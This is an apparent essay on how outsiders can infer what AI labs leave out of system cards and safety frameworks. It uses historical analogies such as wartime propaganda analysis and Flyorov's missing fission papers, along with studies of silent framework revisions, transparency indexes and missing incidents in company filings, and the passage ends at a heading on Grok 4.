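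Other experiments that Jin and colleagues review give mixed results. In a 1989 experiment by Forsythe, Isaac and Palfrey, buyers bid against each other for goods of undisclosed quality and came to treat silence as a sign of low quality, much as theory predicts. Investors also compete with each other, so they may read a lab's silence better than the solitary receivers did. Guarded wording was harder to interpret. In a 2011 experiment by Serra-Garcia, van Damme and Potters, senders with middling information sometimes chose vague messages, and receivers did not interpret them correctly. Li and Schipper found in 2018 that people who had learned to play with one range of numbers struggled to apply what they had learned to another range.

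### What observers of AI labs learn from their mistakes

Most people who watch AI labs are in much the same position as players in the no-feedback condition. They read a system card, form a view about what is missing, and usually never find out whether they were right. Sometimes the missing information does come out, but often months later, after several newer models have been released. Staff at rival labs have written safety reports themselves, so they know which omissions are routine. Players in the game could not learn that from anyone, but the experiment gives no reason to think that experience as a sender is enough to read silence well.

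The feedback that does arrive is also a biased sample. In the earlier example of 36 imaginary releases without a biology section, 12 involved a withheld finding. If leaks eventually expose half of those 12, while only one of the 24 harmless gaps ever gets a public explanation, an observer who learns from the resolved cases will see six concealments out of seven, or 86%, when the true share is 33%. The players who received feedback in the game learned the truth about every blank they saw, so they had no such reason to become too suspicious.

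The game also left no innocent explanation for silence, because senders always had a number, could report it for free, and everyone knew this. A lab may have no result, or a good reason to keep one private, so a generous reading of its silence is more often correct. People who were too trusting in the game would therefore not necessarily be too trusting about a lab. The experiment is better evidence that people misjudge silence than evidence about whether they trust labs too much or too little.

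### Films that critics did not see

Film studios usually show a film to critics before its release, but they withhold about a tenth of films, according to *Let critics see the movie in advance* (2012), a post on the blog Conversable Economist. Filmgoers know that a studio has seen its own film, so they can't attribute its silence to a lack of information. Brown, Camerer and Lovallo (2013) report that withheld films tend to be of below-average quality. A sceptical filmgoer should therefore treat a missing review as a bad sign.

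Many filmgoers apparently don't realize that a film withheld from critics is likely to be worse. Brown, Camerer and Lovallo (2012), in *To Review or Not to Review?*, analysed 1,303 widely released films and found that withholding a film from critics was associated with 10% to 30% more domestic revenue. Fans also tended to be disappointed, which is consistent with their having overestimated the films. The researchers acknowledge that selection may affect the estimate, since studios choose which films to withhold. For example, they might mainly withhold horror films that would draw an audience anyway.

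An earlier draft of *To Review or Not to Review?*, which covered 856 films, offers some evidence against that explanation. It found a 15% gain at the domestic box office but none in foreign markets or DVD sales. Reviews have usually appeared by the time a film reaches those buyers, so ignorance of its quality should matter less. If the gain came from a loyal audience, those fans would presumably buy the DVD too.

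Studios in that draft withheld only 7% of their films, although withholding seemed profitable. The draft's explanation is that studios overestimate how strategically filmgoers think. The senders in the laboratory had judged their audience almost perfectly, after many rounds with the same kind of receiver. An AI lab that similarly overestimates its readers' scepticism would publish some mediocre results that it could have hidden without much damage.

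Filmgoers also had a harder task than participants in the laboratory experiment, who were shown a blank space where information was withheld. Someone who sees an advert for a film may never notice that reviews are missing. A missing system card is easy to spot, and reporters noticed when Grok 4 was released without one. A missing test in a two-hundred-page card is much harder to find unless the reader brings a list of expected tests.

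### What wartime analysts inferred from propaganda

During World War II, a unit of the US Federal Communications Commission studied German radio and newspapers for clues to what the Nazi leadership was planning. Alexander George of the RAND Corporation, a research institute, reconstructed the analysts' reasoning and compared their conclusions with German documents that became available after the war. The CIA's *Propaganda Analysis, by Alexander L. George*, a review of his 1959 book, describes 20 case studies, ranging from German expectations of an Allied landing in 1942 to the prospects of a German offensive in Russia in 1943.

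In an earlier article, *Prediction of Political Action by Means of Propaganda Analysis* (1956), George states that he chose cases in which historical material allowed some check on the inference. The success rate in his book likewise covers only inferences he could score, so it is weak evidence of how well analysts infer matters that left no trace in orders or diaries. George also knew how events had turned out when he judged whether the analysts had been right, which made it tempting to read vague inferences generously.

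The strength of the checks varies between cases. One of the firmest is for the inference, drawn from German propaganda, that Germany planned no major offensive in Russia in the summer of 1943. In his order of March 1943, Hitler spoke only of taking the initiative in certain sectors, and the attack at Kursk that July was limited compared with the offensives of the two previous summers. In May, Walter Bedell Smith had brought back to General Eisenhower's headquarters, from conferences in Washington, an appraisal that Germany was about to attack on a "monstrous" scale. On this question, the propaganda was a better guide than some of the Allies' other intelligence.

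After Japan court-martialled and executed captured Allied airmen, the German press did not suggest that Germany should too, and this omission reflected an actual policy decision. Joseph Goebbels, the propaganda minister, wrote in his diary in May 1943 that Hitler had no intention of following the Japanese example. Goebbels added that the press could mention the strong language coming from Japan but should not suggest that Germany do the same.

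The evidence about Brazil is weaker. German broadcasts to the country changed in tone and content before submarines torpedoed five Brazilian ships on 15 August 1942. Hitler had authorised an attack in May, but George found only indirect evidence that the broadcasters had coordinated with the navy.

The analysts also missed things. When they studied what Germany expected of an Allied second front in 1942, they looked for concern about a landing across the English Channel or in northern Europe. According to the CIA's reviewer, nobody had briefed them to look for concern about North Africa, where the Allies landed that November. An outsider who reads system cards only for biological risks could similarly miss a change in the section on cyberattacks.

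### From the text to the calculation behind it

Early wartime analysts had hoped to find a single pattern in propaganda that regularly preceded Nazi initiatives. They had to revise that assumption because a government has different reasons to speak or keep quiet about different plans. It may want to prepare its people for a shock such as a declaration of war, but it can let a victory or a larger food ration come as a pleasant surprise. It may also say little about an offensive if it doubts the offensive will succeed.

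The FCC analysts therefore developed what George called the indirect method. They first asked what the propagandist was trying to achieve with a text, then what the leadership must have known, expected or intended for that aim to make sense. George compares the reasoning to an imaginary experiment in which the analyst changes one circumstance at a time and considers how the propaganda would have differed.

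The best-known example concerns the V-weapons, the flying bombs and rockets that Germany later fired at Britain. In 1943, German propaganda was promising retaliation, and Allied aircraft had photographed strange installations in northern France. The British Air Ministry thought they were launching sites. When months passed without an attack, some senior Allied officers suggested that the sites were a gigantic hoax to draw bombers away from real targets.

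The CIA's reviewer credits the successful analysis of the V-weapon propaganda to British analysts and writes that the Americans did less well. The British argument can be set out in three steps:

1. Text: German propaganda promised the German public retaliation against Britain.
2. Propaganda aim: Goebbels wanted to raise morale. The analysts assumed that he would not deliberately mislead his own people about something this important, since a broken promise would hurt morale later.
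3. Policy calculation: the leadership must really have had a new weapon and expected to use it fairly soon. The analysts reckoned that Goebbels would allow himself three months at most between promise and fulfilment, which let them estimate the date the Germans had in mind.

Goebbels' diary partly confirms this reasoning. On 10 September 1943 he recorded that Hitler had told him British air raids on the research station at Peenemünde and on launching sites had set preparations back by four to eight weeks. So the weapon was real and the leaders were working to a timetable, but the first flying bombs did not hit London until June 1944. Readers of the propaganda could infer what the leaders expected, but not that the leaders were too optimistic about the date.

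The inference depends mostly on step 2, the assumption that Goebbels would not invent a weapon to get through a bad winter. If he had been willing to, the broadcasts would have meant almost nothing. Analysts could defend the assumption because they had years of his output and could see how careful he usually was with promises to the home audience.

### The missing fission papers

In 1942 Georgy Flyorov, a Soviet physicist serving as a lieutenant, noticed that articles on nuclear subjects had disappeared from recent foreign scientific journals. According to Scientific Russia's *В 1913 году родился русский физик Георгий Флёров*, he concluded that Western scientists were secretly working on a nuclear weapon, which they were, and wrote to Stalin to urge the Soviet Union to build one.

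Flyorov was unusually well placed to notice the gap. According to the Nuclear Museum's timeline of his life, he and Konstantin Petrzhak discovered in 1940 that a uranium nucleus can split without being struck by anything, which is called spontaneous fission. He knew that fission was a new subject with plenty left to publish.

The silence was informative because fission papers had been appearing steadily before it. If journals had carried an average of four a month (an invented figure), each arriving independently, a month with none would occur by chance about 2% of the time, and three such months in a row about six times in a million. Under a policy of secrecy, three empty months would be expected, so Flyorov could dismiss chance almost completely.

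Flyorov still had to choose between several explanations for the missing papers. The war might have moved physicists to other work such as radar, but that would have reduced the number of papers on other subjects too, and it was the nuclear ones that had vanished. Secrecy was a better explanation. It was less certain that secrecy meant a bomb, because physicists might have stopped publishing as a precaution before any government had committed to building one. Flyorov's knowledge of what fission might do, which the journals could not supply, made a bomb project plausible.

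Moscow also had intelligence reports, so it did not depend on his inference. Högselius and Klüppelberg write in *Bomb Geographies* that, soon after the German invasion of June 1941, Soviet intelligence had reported large British and American efforts. The archive's introduction to Kurchatov's *Letter, Igor V. Kurchatov, Director Soviet Nuclear Program, Lavrenti Beria* attributes the small Soviet programme that began around the end of 1942 to intelligence reports and urging from scientists. Because the spies and the journals were separate sources, their agreement was much stronger evidence than two newspapers repeating one leak.

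The story is also famous because Flyorov was right. People rarely tell stories about readers who noticed a gap in a journal, suspected a secret weapon and were wrong, so his success doesn't show how often such inferences are right.

### Testing a structured method

Intelligence agencies teach techniques meant to stop analysts from seizing on a favourite explanation. One of the most popular is Richards Heuer's analysis of competing hypotheses. The analyst draws a table with hypotheses as columns and evidence as rows, marks how consistent each item is with each hypothesis, and discards evidence that fits every hypothesis equally well. The analyst then picks the hypothesis with the least evidence against it, ignoring the evidence in its favour, and checks how much the conclusion depends on particular assumptions.

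Dhami, Belton and Mandel (2019), in *The “analysis of competing hypotheses” in intelligence analysis*, tested the technique on 50 British intelligence analysts. They randomly assigned half to a half-day of training and asked them to use it, while the others worked as they liked. All of them judged which of four fictional tribes a captured man came from, knowing how large each tribe was and how common each of 12 characteristics was within it. The largest tribe made up 45% of the population, but combining all the evidence made a tribe with 30% of the population the most likely answer, with a probability of 46%.

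Training made almost no difference to accuracy. Nine of the 25 trained analysts chose the right tribe (36%), as did eight of the 24 untrained analysts who gave an answer (33%). Random guessing would be right 25% of the time. With groups this small, the trial could have missed a moderate benefit, but a large one is unlikely.

The analysts' written workings help explain the result. Only 12% of the trained analysts used the base rates (the sizes of the tribes), compared with 52% of the untrained. The technique does not include a step for base rates. Trained analysts were better at asking which evidence could distinguish between the tribes, and 60% of them tested how far their conclusion depended on their assumptions, compared with 4% of the untrained. But only five trained analysts followed the rule of counting only contrary evidence, and nine reached a final answer that did not match their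 own table, so the trial measured the technique as analysts actually use it.

Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami (2018), in *Boosting intelligence analysts' judgment accuracy*, examined the probabilities that analysts gave in the same experiment. The trained group's probabilities were less coherent and marginally less accurate. Both papers describe the same analysts, so they count as one test of the method.

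Dhami and colleagues expect the technique to do no better on real intelligence problems, where evidence is unreliable and someone may be trying to mislead the analyst. That is plausible, but they didn't test it in their trial. A table of hypotheses might be more useful when the main danger is forgetting one. Participants in the trial didn't face that danger, because they were all given the four tribes to consider. Observers of AI labs do forget hypotheses, especially the possibility that the lab itself doesn't know about a problem.

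Tarn's biology section is twice as likely to be missing if Tarn is withholding a finding than if it isn't. An analyst who looks only for contradictions might discard this evidence, because the section's absence is consistent with all four possible internal states. An analyst who uses the evidence but starts from even odds instead of the base rate will put the probability of concealment at 67% instead of 33%.

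### Applying these methods to AI labs

The most useful habit to borrow from the propaganda analysts is comparing small changes in wording. The CIA's reviewer thought it especially valuable to compare what a propagandist tells different audiences. AI labs also address several audiences, so their system cards, prospectuses and policy submissions can be compared in the same way.

Suppose Tarn's cards for three models state that "the model gives no meaningful help with biological weapons", and the fourth states that "the model does not cross our biological weapons threshold". An observer using the indirect method would ask why Tarn might want the new sentence. The model may now give some help, and Tarn wants a statement that is still true, or lawyers may have imposed a standard formula. The section on cyberattacks can help decide between these explanations. If its wording changed in the same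 way, a legal formula is the more likely explanation, but if only the biology wording changed, a new test result becomes more likely. Flyorov's inference relied on the same kind of comparison, between nuclear papers and everything else in the journals.

AI labs are harder to read in this way than Nazi Germany was. Goebbels controlled German propaganda closely, so a change in wording was likely to be deliberate. A system card has many authors, and its wording may change just because a new author writes differently. The FCC analysts also had new broadcasts every day, while a lab may publish only a few comparable cards a year.

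A short record limits what an observer can learn when a lab breaks a habit. A rule from the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace roughly estimates this limit. If something has happened n times without exception, and nothing else is known about how often it fails, the rule puts the chance of an exception next time at 1/(n + 2). Suppose, as before, that a lab withholding a finding omits the biology section 60% of the time and that the base rate of concealment is 20%. The rule then gives the chance that a lab that isn't withholding a finding omits the section.

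| Earlier reports without a gap | Chance of an innocent omission | Likelihood ratio | Probability of a withheld finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 17% | 3.6 | 47% |
| 10 | 8% | 7.2 | 64% |
| 100 | 1% | 61 | 94% |

Flyorov's position was closer to the last row, and observers of most AI labs are nearer the first. Even a long record is informative only while conditions stay the same. If Tarn has just halved its testing team or moved its release forward by a month, its old habits are weak evidence of how often it would now leave out a section for innocent reasons.

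## How much safety documents leave out

The omission rates in the Tarn examples were invented. Researchers have counted omissions in real documents, including safety frameworks and the reports that companies file for investors, and their counts can replace some of the invented rates.

### Changes that developers do not announce

When a developer revises its safety framework, it usually publishes an account of the changes, such as a changelog or blog post, which saves readers from comparing two long documents line by line. In *Silent Revision*, Zhu (2026) measured how much readers would miss by relying on these accounts. Zhu collected the frameworks that 12 developers had published after the 2024 AI summit in Seoul and compared 12 pairs of consecutive versions from the seven developers that had revised theirs.

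The comparison covered 710 commitments, including new ones. A commitment is a statement in which a developer undertakes to do something, whether it "must", "will" or only "may" do it. The coding had three steps:

1. Find the matching commitment in the next version, or establish that there is none.
2. Decide whether any change was material, meaning that it altered what the commitment covers, when it applies, who must act, how strongly it binds, what the developer will disclose or what follows from a test result.
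3. Decide whether someone who read only the developer's account would learn that this commitment had changed, and in which direction.

Meta announced one of its changes in full. Its changelog gave both the old rule for models above its "high" risk threshold ("Do not release") and the new one ("Deploy with mitigations"). Microsoft announced a change only partly. It had promised to discuss improvements to its framework every six months, then changed this to at least every twelve. It described the change as "adjusting the update cadence", so readers could not tell whether the discussions would become more or less frequent. OpenAI had promised to keep enabling outside researchers and governments to test its models, but the next version had only a discretionary clause on third-party evaluation. None of the twelve items in the changelog covered this change, which Zhu coded as silent.

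xAI published no account of any of its four revisions. The other eight revisions contained 392 material changes, which the developers announced as follows.

| Revision | Material changes | Announced in full | Announced in part | Silent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic 1.0 to 2.0 | 79 | 35 | 32 | 12 |
| Anthropic 2.2 to 3.0 | 86 | 28 | 31 | 27 |
| OpenAI beta to 2 | 42 | 18 | 14 | 10 |
| Google DeepMind 2.0 to 3.0 | 32 | 8 | 11 | 13 |
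| Google DeepMind 3.0 to 3.1 | 27 | 14 | 10 | 3 |
| Meta 1.1 to 2 | 81 | 27 | 20 | 34 |
| Microsoft 1 to 2026 | 21 | 3 | 5 | 13 |
| Naver 2024 to 2.0 | 24 | 7 | 11 | 6 |

Silent revisions made up 64% of the changes if partial announcements count as silence, and 30% if only changes with no hint at all count. For more than half of the changes in the 64%, the developer had at least pointed to the right part of the document.

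Longer accounts were not clearly more complete. Anthropic's account of version 3.0 ran to more than 14,000 words and did not fully announce 67% of the changes. Google DeepMind's account of version 3.1 had 358 words and did not fully announce 48%, the lowest share among the eight revisions. The number of separate items in an account seemed to matter more than its length, although eight revisions are too few to be sure.

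The only reliable form was a redline, a copy of the document with every edit marked. Anthropic publishes redlines for most of its revisions, but did not for version 3.0, the largest revision. Zhu traced one redlined revision, from 3.0 to 3.1, and found that the redline marked all five material changes. In its two written summaries of that revision, Anthropic did not fully announce two of them.

These counts can be used to estimate how likely a particular commitment, such as a promise to test for biological weapons, is to have changed when the changelog doesn't mention it. In the eight revisions with a changelog, developers materially changed 241 of the 361 commitments in the earlier versions, a base rate of 67%, or odds of 2 to 1. The changelog gave no hint of the change in 77 of those 241 cases, or 32%. When a commitment had not changed, there was nothing to announce, so the changelog was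 almost certain not to mention it. The likelihood ratio for "this commitment changed" is therefore about 0.32, which lowers the odds to 0.64 to 1 and the probability to 39%. An omission from the changelog is mildly reassuring, but a reader who takes it to mean that the commitment is unchanged will be wrong about two times in five.

Most of those eight revisions were major rewrites, but between versions 3.0 and 3.1, Anthropic changed only four of about 60 existing commitments. With that base rate and the same likelihood ratio, if no change to a commitment was mentioned, the probability that it had changed would be about 2%.

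### How firm the counts are

No human coded the changes independently of Zhu. One of Anthropic's Claude AI models first coded all 710 rows, following Zhu's written rules. Zhu then reviewed 244 of the rows individually and spot-checked 45 of the rest. Three fresh runs of the same model disagreed with the resulting codes on 249 rows. Zhu examined those rows again, and other instances of the model recoded them without seeing the earlier answers. Finally, two different Claude models coded a sample of 50 rows.

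Agreement among these coders shows that Claude models can apply Zhu's rules fairly consistently, but not that another person would have written the same rules or drawn the lines in the same places. Anthropic also made the models and wrote some of the frameworks they coded, which supplied 165 of the 392 changes. The results for the two Anthropic revisions were close to the average, so there is no obvious sign of favouritism, but a human coder would be a better check.

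The strict rate fell only slightly during the rechecking, from 67% to 64%. The lenient rate fell from 53% to 30%, because Zhu decided that many accounts had hinted at a change after all. The 39% calculated above depends on what counts as a hint, and would have been roughly 50% under the earlier codes.

### Weakened commitments and intent

Developers weakened commitments far more often than they strengthened them. Across all 12 pairs, 75% of the commitments they changed were weakened, removed or moved to another document. Including the 173 new commitments lowers that share to just under half of all material changes. Zhu also counted commitments as weakened if they became stronger in one respect and weaker in another. Without these mixed cases, the 75% falls to 70%.

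Developers were also less open about weakening their commitments than about strengthening them. On the strict standard, 70% of weakenings were silent, compared with 52% of strengthenings. On the lenient standard the figures were 33% and 30%, so developers at least hinted at both kinds of change about equally often but were less likely to state a weakening clearly. Google DeepMind, for instance, had defined one danger threshold as AI progress "substantially accelerating (e.g. 2x) from 2020–2024 rates". It replaced this with "substantially accelerating from historical rates", which gives no number, and announced that it had "sharpened" its definitions.

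Zhu considers two explanations from the sociology of organisations. Diane Vaughan attributed the Challenger space shuttle disaster partly to specialisation, which kept any one part of NASA from seeing the whole problem. Specialisation would also leave gaps in a changelog, but there is no reason to expect it to omit unflattering changes more often than flattering ones. Other sociologists describe organisations that display rules to outsiders while doing something different in practice. Such organisations would probably say less about unflattering changes, so the asymmetry fits this explanation better. Zhu still does not infer intent, since the people who write changelogs may simply be proud of the new measures they worked on.

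The asymmetry also rests on few cases. It appears in seven of the eight revisions, but four of those contain only two to four strengthenings each, so recoding a single change could reverse the result for some of them.

The asymmetry is of little practical use to a reader who finds an unannounced change. In these eight revisions, 78% of all changes to existing commitments weakened them, compared with 82% of those that the developer had not fully announced.

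The best protection is to keep old copies and compare the texts. The Midas Project, a non-profit, runs the AI Policy Watchtower, which logs edits to AI companies' policies, including unannounced ones. Version numbers alone are unreliable. In March 2025 Meta replaced its framework with an edited file still labelled version 1.1. The old text covered models that would match or exceed the most capable existing ones, while the new text covered only models that would exceed them. Anthropic has a separate compliance document with a changelog covering four versions, but it has withdrawn the first three, so outsiders can't check the changelog against them.

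### What a disclosure score measures

Indexes of AI companies can show how common an omission is. Researchers at Stanford, MIT and Princeton have published the Foundation Model Transparency Index since 2023. They score developers on 100 indicators, most of which concern whether the developer has publicly disclosed specific information. The latest edition, from December 2025, covers 13 companies. According to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), 30% of the companies contacted agreed to submit a report on themselves, down from 74% a year earlier. For six companies, the researchers gathered the information themselves and used an AI agent to look for anything they had missed.

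AI companies' average transparency score fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to 40, according to the paper *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) (the project's website gives 41). The fall is weaker evidence of growing secrecy than it looks, because the researchers raised the standard for several indicators, added new ones, and scored four companies for the first time. Those four received 32, 26, 14 and 14. Without them, the average would have fallen only about half as far, to about 49. Some companies did become much less open by this measure. Meta's score dropped from 60 to 31, according to Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline*.

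The detailed results are more useful than the average for interpreting a gap. Amazon, Google, Midjourney, Mistral, OpenAI and xAI scored zero for basic information about their models, such as size and architecture. So if Google does not disclose the size of its next model, the omission has a likelihood ratio close to 1 for almost any hypothesis about danger. The same omission by IBM, which scored 95 overall, would deserve more attention. Stanford HAI concludes that transparency depends mainly on how much each company chooses to prioritise it, rather than on industry-wide incentives. If so, a company's own past reports give better base rates than an industry average.

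The AI Agent Index has 45 entries for each of 30 agents, which are products that carry out tasks with little supervision. It found no public information for 198 of the 1,350 entries, or 15%. That average covers very different questions. Almost every company publishes what its agent is for, but far fewer may publish how they tested it for safety, so 15% is a poor estimate of how likely any particular entry is to be missing.

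The third index, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (July 2026), grades companies on disclosure and conduct together. Reviewers assessed nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas, including current harms, governance and information sharing. Anthropic received the highest grade, a C+. OpenAI and Google DeepMind received a C, Meta a D+, and Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud a D-. xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed.

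The separate marks are a better guide to openness than the overall grade. Anthropic received a B+ for information sharing but a D+ for existential safety, the highest mark any company received in that category. A company can also lose marks for a policy that it announced openly. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reports that the reviewers said Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped earlier commitments to pause development.

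None of these scores shows what a company found when it tested a model. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) warns that the grades do not certify how safely individual models perform. A point for disclosure shows that information is public, but not whether it is accurate or reassuring. A lab that openly reported that it had run no biology tests could outscore a lab that ran twenty good ones and published nothing. A low score is most useful as a warning that the company routinely leaves information out, which makes any particular omission hard to interpret.

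### Comparing a system card with earlier promises

A close reading of a system card starts with a list of what should be in it. One way to build the list is to ask the same questions about every release in a model family. *What Carries Forward?* (2026) does this for pretraining, the first and largest stage of training. It applies 24 of the transparency index's indicators to 41 releases or groups of variants from 17 families. For safety testing, the list should include every test in the developer's previous card and every test its safety framework requires.

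Checking whether a lab left out a required assessment takes the framework that was in force when the model came out. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's framework required a comprehensive assessment when a model was notably more capable than the last one assessed, which it defined as a fourfold increase in "effective compute" (computing power adjusted for more efficient methods). Version 3.0 replaced this trigger with risk reports every three to six months. Anthropic announced the new schedule but not the end of the old trigger. If Anthropic had then released a much larger model without its own assessment, a reader relying on version 2.2 would have wrongly accused it of breaking a commitment.

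xAI's documents are a good test of the method. In December 2025, its framework allowed deployment only if a model's dishonesty rate was below 50% on a test called MASK, and the company planned to add thresholds based on other tests. In June 2026, xAI replaced the number with a general requirement that each risk and the overall risk be acceptable with a margin of security. It published no account of the revision.

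One explanation is that a new model was doing badly on MASK. Another is that xAI's lawyers rewrote the framework to fit European rules, whose vocabulary the new sentence resembles. The rest of the document can help to choose between them, as the cyberattack section could with Tarn's changed wording. Zhu counted 44 material changes in this revision: 24 weakenings, 10 strengthenings and 10 additions. A rewrite on that scale is more likely to have a general cause than to have begun with one poor test result. The new wording will make xAI's next system card harder to interpret, because a missing MASK score is a much less conspicuous gap under the June text than it would have been under the December text.

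Once the list exists, dropped tests are easy to find. The usual innocent explanation is that models had begun to score close to 100%, so the test no longer distinguished between them. A developer that dropped a test for this reason can say so in one sentence and will often have a harder test to replace it. If Tarn drops a biology test on which its last model scored 55% and doesn't replace it, high scores can't be the reason.

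Results also need a comparison. Suppose Tarn's model correctly diagnoses 60% of the faults in a set of laboratory procedures. That figure is alarming if trained biologists manage 40%, and much less so if they manage 95%. Readers would also benefit from knowing what the previous model scored and what score Tarn would have considered dangerous before it ran the test. In 2025 Zach Stein-Perlman, who followed AI companies' safety practices, argued that reports from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic often contained strong results on dangerous tasks without explaining why such results meant that the models were safe. The models he wrote about are long out of date, so his critique is now more useful as a checklist than as a description of current reports.

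A reader should also check whether the developer tested the model with its safeguards on or off. If Tarn reports only that the finished product refused 98% of requests for help with pathogens, outsiders can't tell how much the model could help someone who got past the refusals. Results from tests without safeguards would show what the model can do, but not how much of that ability customers can reach. Meta's revised framework makes both results necessary because it allows the release of a model that crossed the "high" threshold before mitigations were applied, if there is strong evidence that the mitigations reduce the risk to moderate or lower.

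Stein-Perlman's other complaint was about weak elicitation, which means failing to draw out what a model can do. A tester might give the model only one attempt, no software tools or too little time, or might test a version that has been trained to refuse. If a model completes a hacking task in 20% of attempts and the attempts are independent, its chance of at least one success in ten attempts is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or 89%. An attacker can usually try again, so 89% may be closer to the real danger than 20%. A card could accurately report either number, so a success rate is difficult to use without the number of attempts.

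Zhu's study of silent revisions excluded system cards, so the 64% figure does not apply to them. Testing teams also change their methods more often than companies change their policies, and for better reasons. Until someone counts dropped tests in the same way, a reader has to estimate the rate from the developer's earlier cards, and the estimate will be uncertain because there are few of them.

### Incidents missing from company filings

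Companies listed on US stock exchanges must disclose risks that a reasonable investor would consider important, and investors can sue them over misleading statements. Silence in their filings should be more informative than silence in a voluntary report. In *The AI incident disclosure shadow*, Chincholikar and Chawla (2026) tested this with 307 incidents from the AI Incident Database, a public collection of AI-related harms that relies on media reports. The incidents involved 21 listed companies, and Alphabet and Meta accounted for more than half of them. For each incident, they searched the annual, quarterly and current reports that the company filed over the next 12 months.

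The companies identified four of the 307 incidents (1.3%). For three more, they reported a lawsuit or other legal consequence without clearly describing the incident. For 278, the researchers found only general language about the same kind of technology or the same kind of harm, and the language matched both in only 84 of those. They found nothing related for the remaining 22. To check their searches, they read in full every relevant filing for 40 of the incidents and found no missed disclosures.

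Most of the incidents that companies disclosed to investors had a visible cost or a formal legal consequence. Zillow reported an impact of about $304 million, and General Motors reported one of about $478 million from Cruise, its self-driving car business. Companies specifically disclosed two of the 42 most severe incidents, but the whole sample had only seven such disclosures, too few for the study to tell whether severity affects disclosure. The results also don't show that any company broke the law, because an incident can harm people without mattering to the finances of a company as large as Alphabet.

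The omission rate gives a likelihood ratio. Suppose an investor thinks there is a 50% chance that a company's AI caused a newsworthy incident last year, then finds no mention of one in its filings. The probability of finding no mention is 98.7% (303 out of 307) if there was an incident and 100% if there wasn't. The ratio is 0.987, so the investor's estimate should fall from 50% to 49.7%. The study doesn't cover incidents that never reached the press, which companies probably have even less reason to volunteer.

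General warnings about AI are hardly more informative than silence. *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) matched 1,901 incidents to the filings of the companies involved, using AI models to sort both into 24 types of risk. In 45% of cases, the company had disclosed that type of risk before the incident. Among the 845 incidents whose risk type the company disclosed both before and after, the relevant passage did not change in 45% of cases, and in another 44% it changed without adding anything about the risk. The companies themselves reported 1.7% of all the incidents. Both studies draw on the AI Incident Database, so their agreement is not fully independent.

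Warnings can lose their value, as happened in cybersecurity. Allmendinger and colleagues cite research that found companies' cybersecurity risk disclosures were associated with later breaches. The link weakened after the US Securities and Exchange Commission issued guidance in 2011, because companies then began to disclose such risks whether or not they were particularly exposed. When every company is expected to include a warning, readers can learn something only if one is missing.

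AI companies may be leaving out fewer warnings. The share of incidents involving a type of risk that the company disclosed neither before nor after the incident fell from 68% in 2022 to 26% in the first half of 2026. A base rate from 2022 would therefore make missing warnings seem far more common than they now are. But companies disclosed the relevant risk for 67% of incidents in which a system failed or was attacked, and for only 2% of harms to society at large, such as disinformation. Because disclosure of societal harms is so rare, readers can still infer almost nothing from a missing warning about disinformation.

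Safety reports may have similar blind spots. In a study reviewed by Allmendinger and colleagues, Rao and colleagues compared model cards with recorded incidents and found that developers gave little attention to fraud and manipulation. A developer that leaves fraud out of a model card is therefore probably following common practice.

Neither study of filings covers the private companies that matter most here. OpenAI was linked to more incidents than any listed company except Alphabet, and Anthropic was also among the private companies with the most incidents. Anthropic first sold shares to the public in November 2026, so it has no earlier annual reports to compare with its first one. Readers will have to rely on other companies' disclosure rates, which vary widely. Tesla had disclosed the relevant type of risk before 93% of its incidents, and Meta before 41%.

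## Missing and late safety reports whose story later came out

Companies rarely add a missing incident to an old filing. But a lab that releases a model without a system card often publishes one later, as happened several times in 2025, and readers can then check what they had inferred from its absence. The late cards usually contain test results but not test dates, so it is often unclear whether the lab ran the tests late or only published the results late.

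### Gemini 2.5 Pro

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro, which it described as its most capable model, in late March 2025 without publishing a system card. In 2023 it had promised the White House a report on every major public model more powerful than the existing best. Transformer's *Google breaks its promises* concluded only that outsiders did not know whether Google had done any safety evaluations.

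On 2 April a Google DeepMind spokesperson told Fortune that pre-release testing had included "internal development evaluations and assurance evaluations" and that a report was "forthcoming". *Google's latest AI model is missing a key safety report* (Nolan and Kahn, 2025) notes that the statement did not address whether British or American government testers had examined the model. The statement also did not mention dangerous-capability evaluations. Google's assurance evaluations are standard checks of a model's behaviour, for example against the company's content policies. Google tests for dangerous capabilities under a separate policy, the Frontier Safety Framework.

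Google published a short card on 16 April, three weeks after the release. Google's *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025) lists Frontier Safety Framework evaluations among activities "held prior to release" but gives no results. Google said a report on dangerous capabilities was "coming soon". *Google released safety risks report of Gemini 2.5 Pro* (Kahn and Nolan, 2025) reports two possible explanations from Kevin Bankston of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a think tank. Google might not have finished its safety testing even by then, or it might have finished and adopted a policy of holding back results until the model was available to all users.

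Google had published the dangerous-capability results by 9 May, when it updated the *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card*. The model had not reached any "critical capability level", Google's term for an ability that could cause severe harm without further safeguards, but it had reached an alert threshold for help with cyberattacks. Google sets that threshold well below the critical level as an early warning. In one set of hacking challenges, the model solved 75 of 76 easy tasks, 10 of 13 medium ones and 1 of 13 hard ones. Google responded by planning more frequent tests and faster work on safeguards. The missing results therefore included a warning, but nothing that was a reason to withdraw the model under Google's own policy.

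Google published these results while the model was still a preview, so Bankston was wrong about a policy of waiting for the full release. He may have been right to suspect that testing was unfinished. In the May card, Google dropped the words "prior to release" when describing its evaluations. It also wrote that tests of the older Gemini 2.0 had given it confidence that Gemini 2.5 was unlikely to reach a critical level. Google would have needed that argument less if it had already tested Gemini 2.5 itself. But it rewrote much of the section at the same time, so the dropped words may mean nothing. In April, it had also listed the tests as coming before the release.

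By Google's account, it ran ordinary safety tests before releasing the model. It either withheld a finding on dangerous capabilities for up to six weeks or released the model before it had one.

Some results are also missing from the May card because Google didn't run the tests. The card covers a newer version of the model, dated 6 May, for which Google repeated only some of the cybersecurity tests. Google entered "N/A" for the other areas, which were weapons of mass destruction, AI research and deceptive behaviour. It gave its reason openly, so readers can dispute it. Google argued that the March version had scored low enough in those areas that the newer version was unlikely to reach a critical level.

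A reader today could easily miss the delay, because Google DeepMind's *Model cards*, which lists the company's cards, gives only the date of the latest update for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 27 June 2025.

### Grok 4

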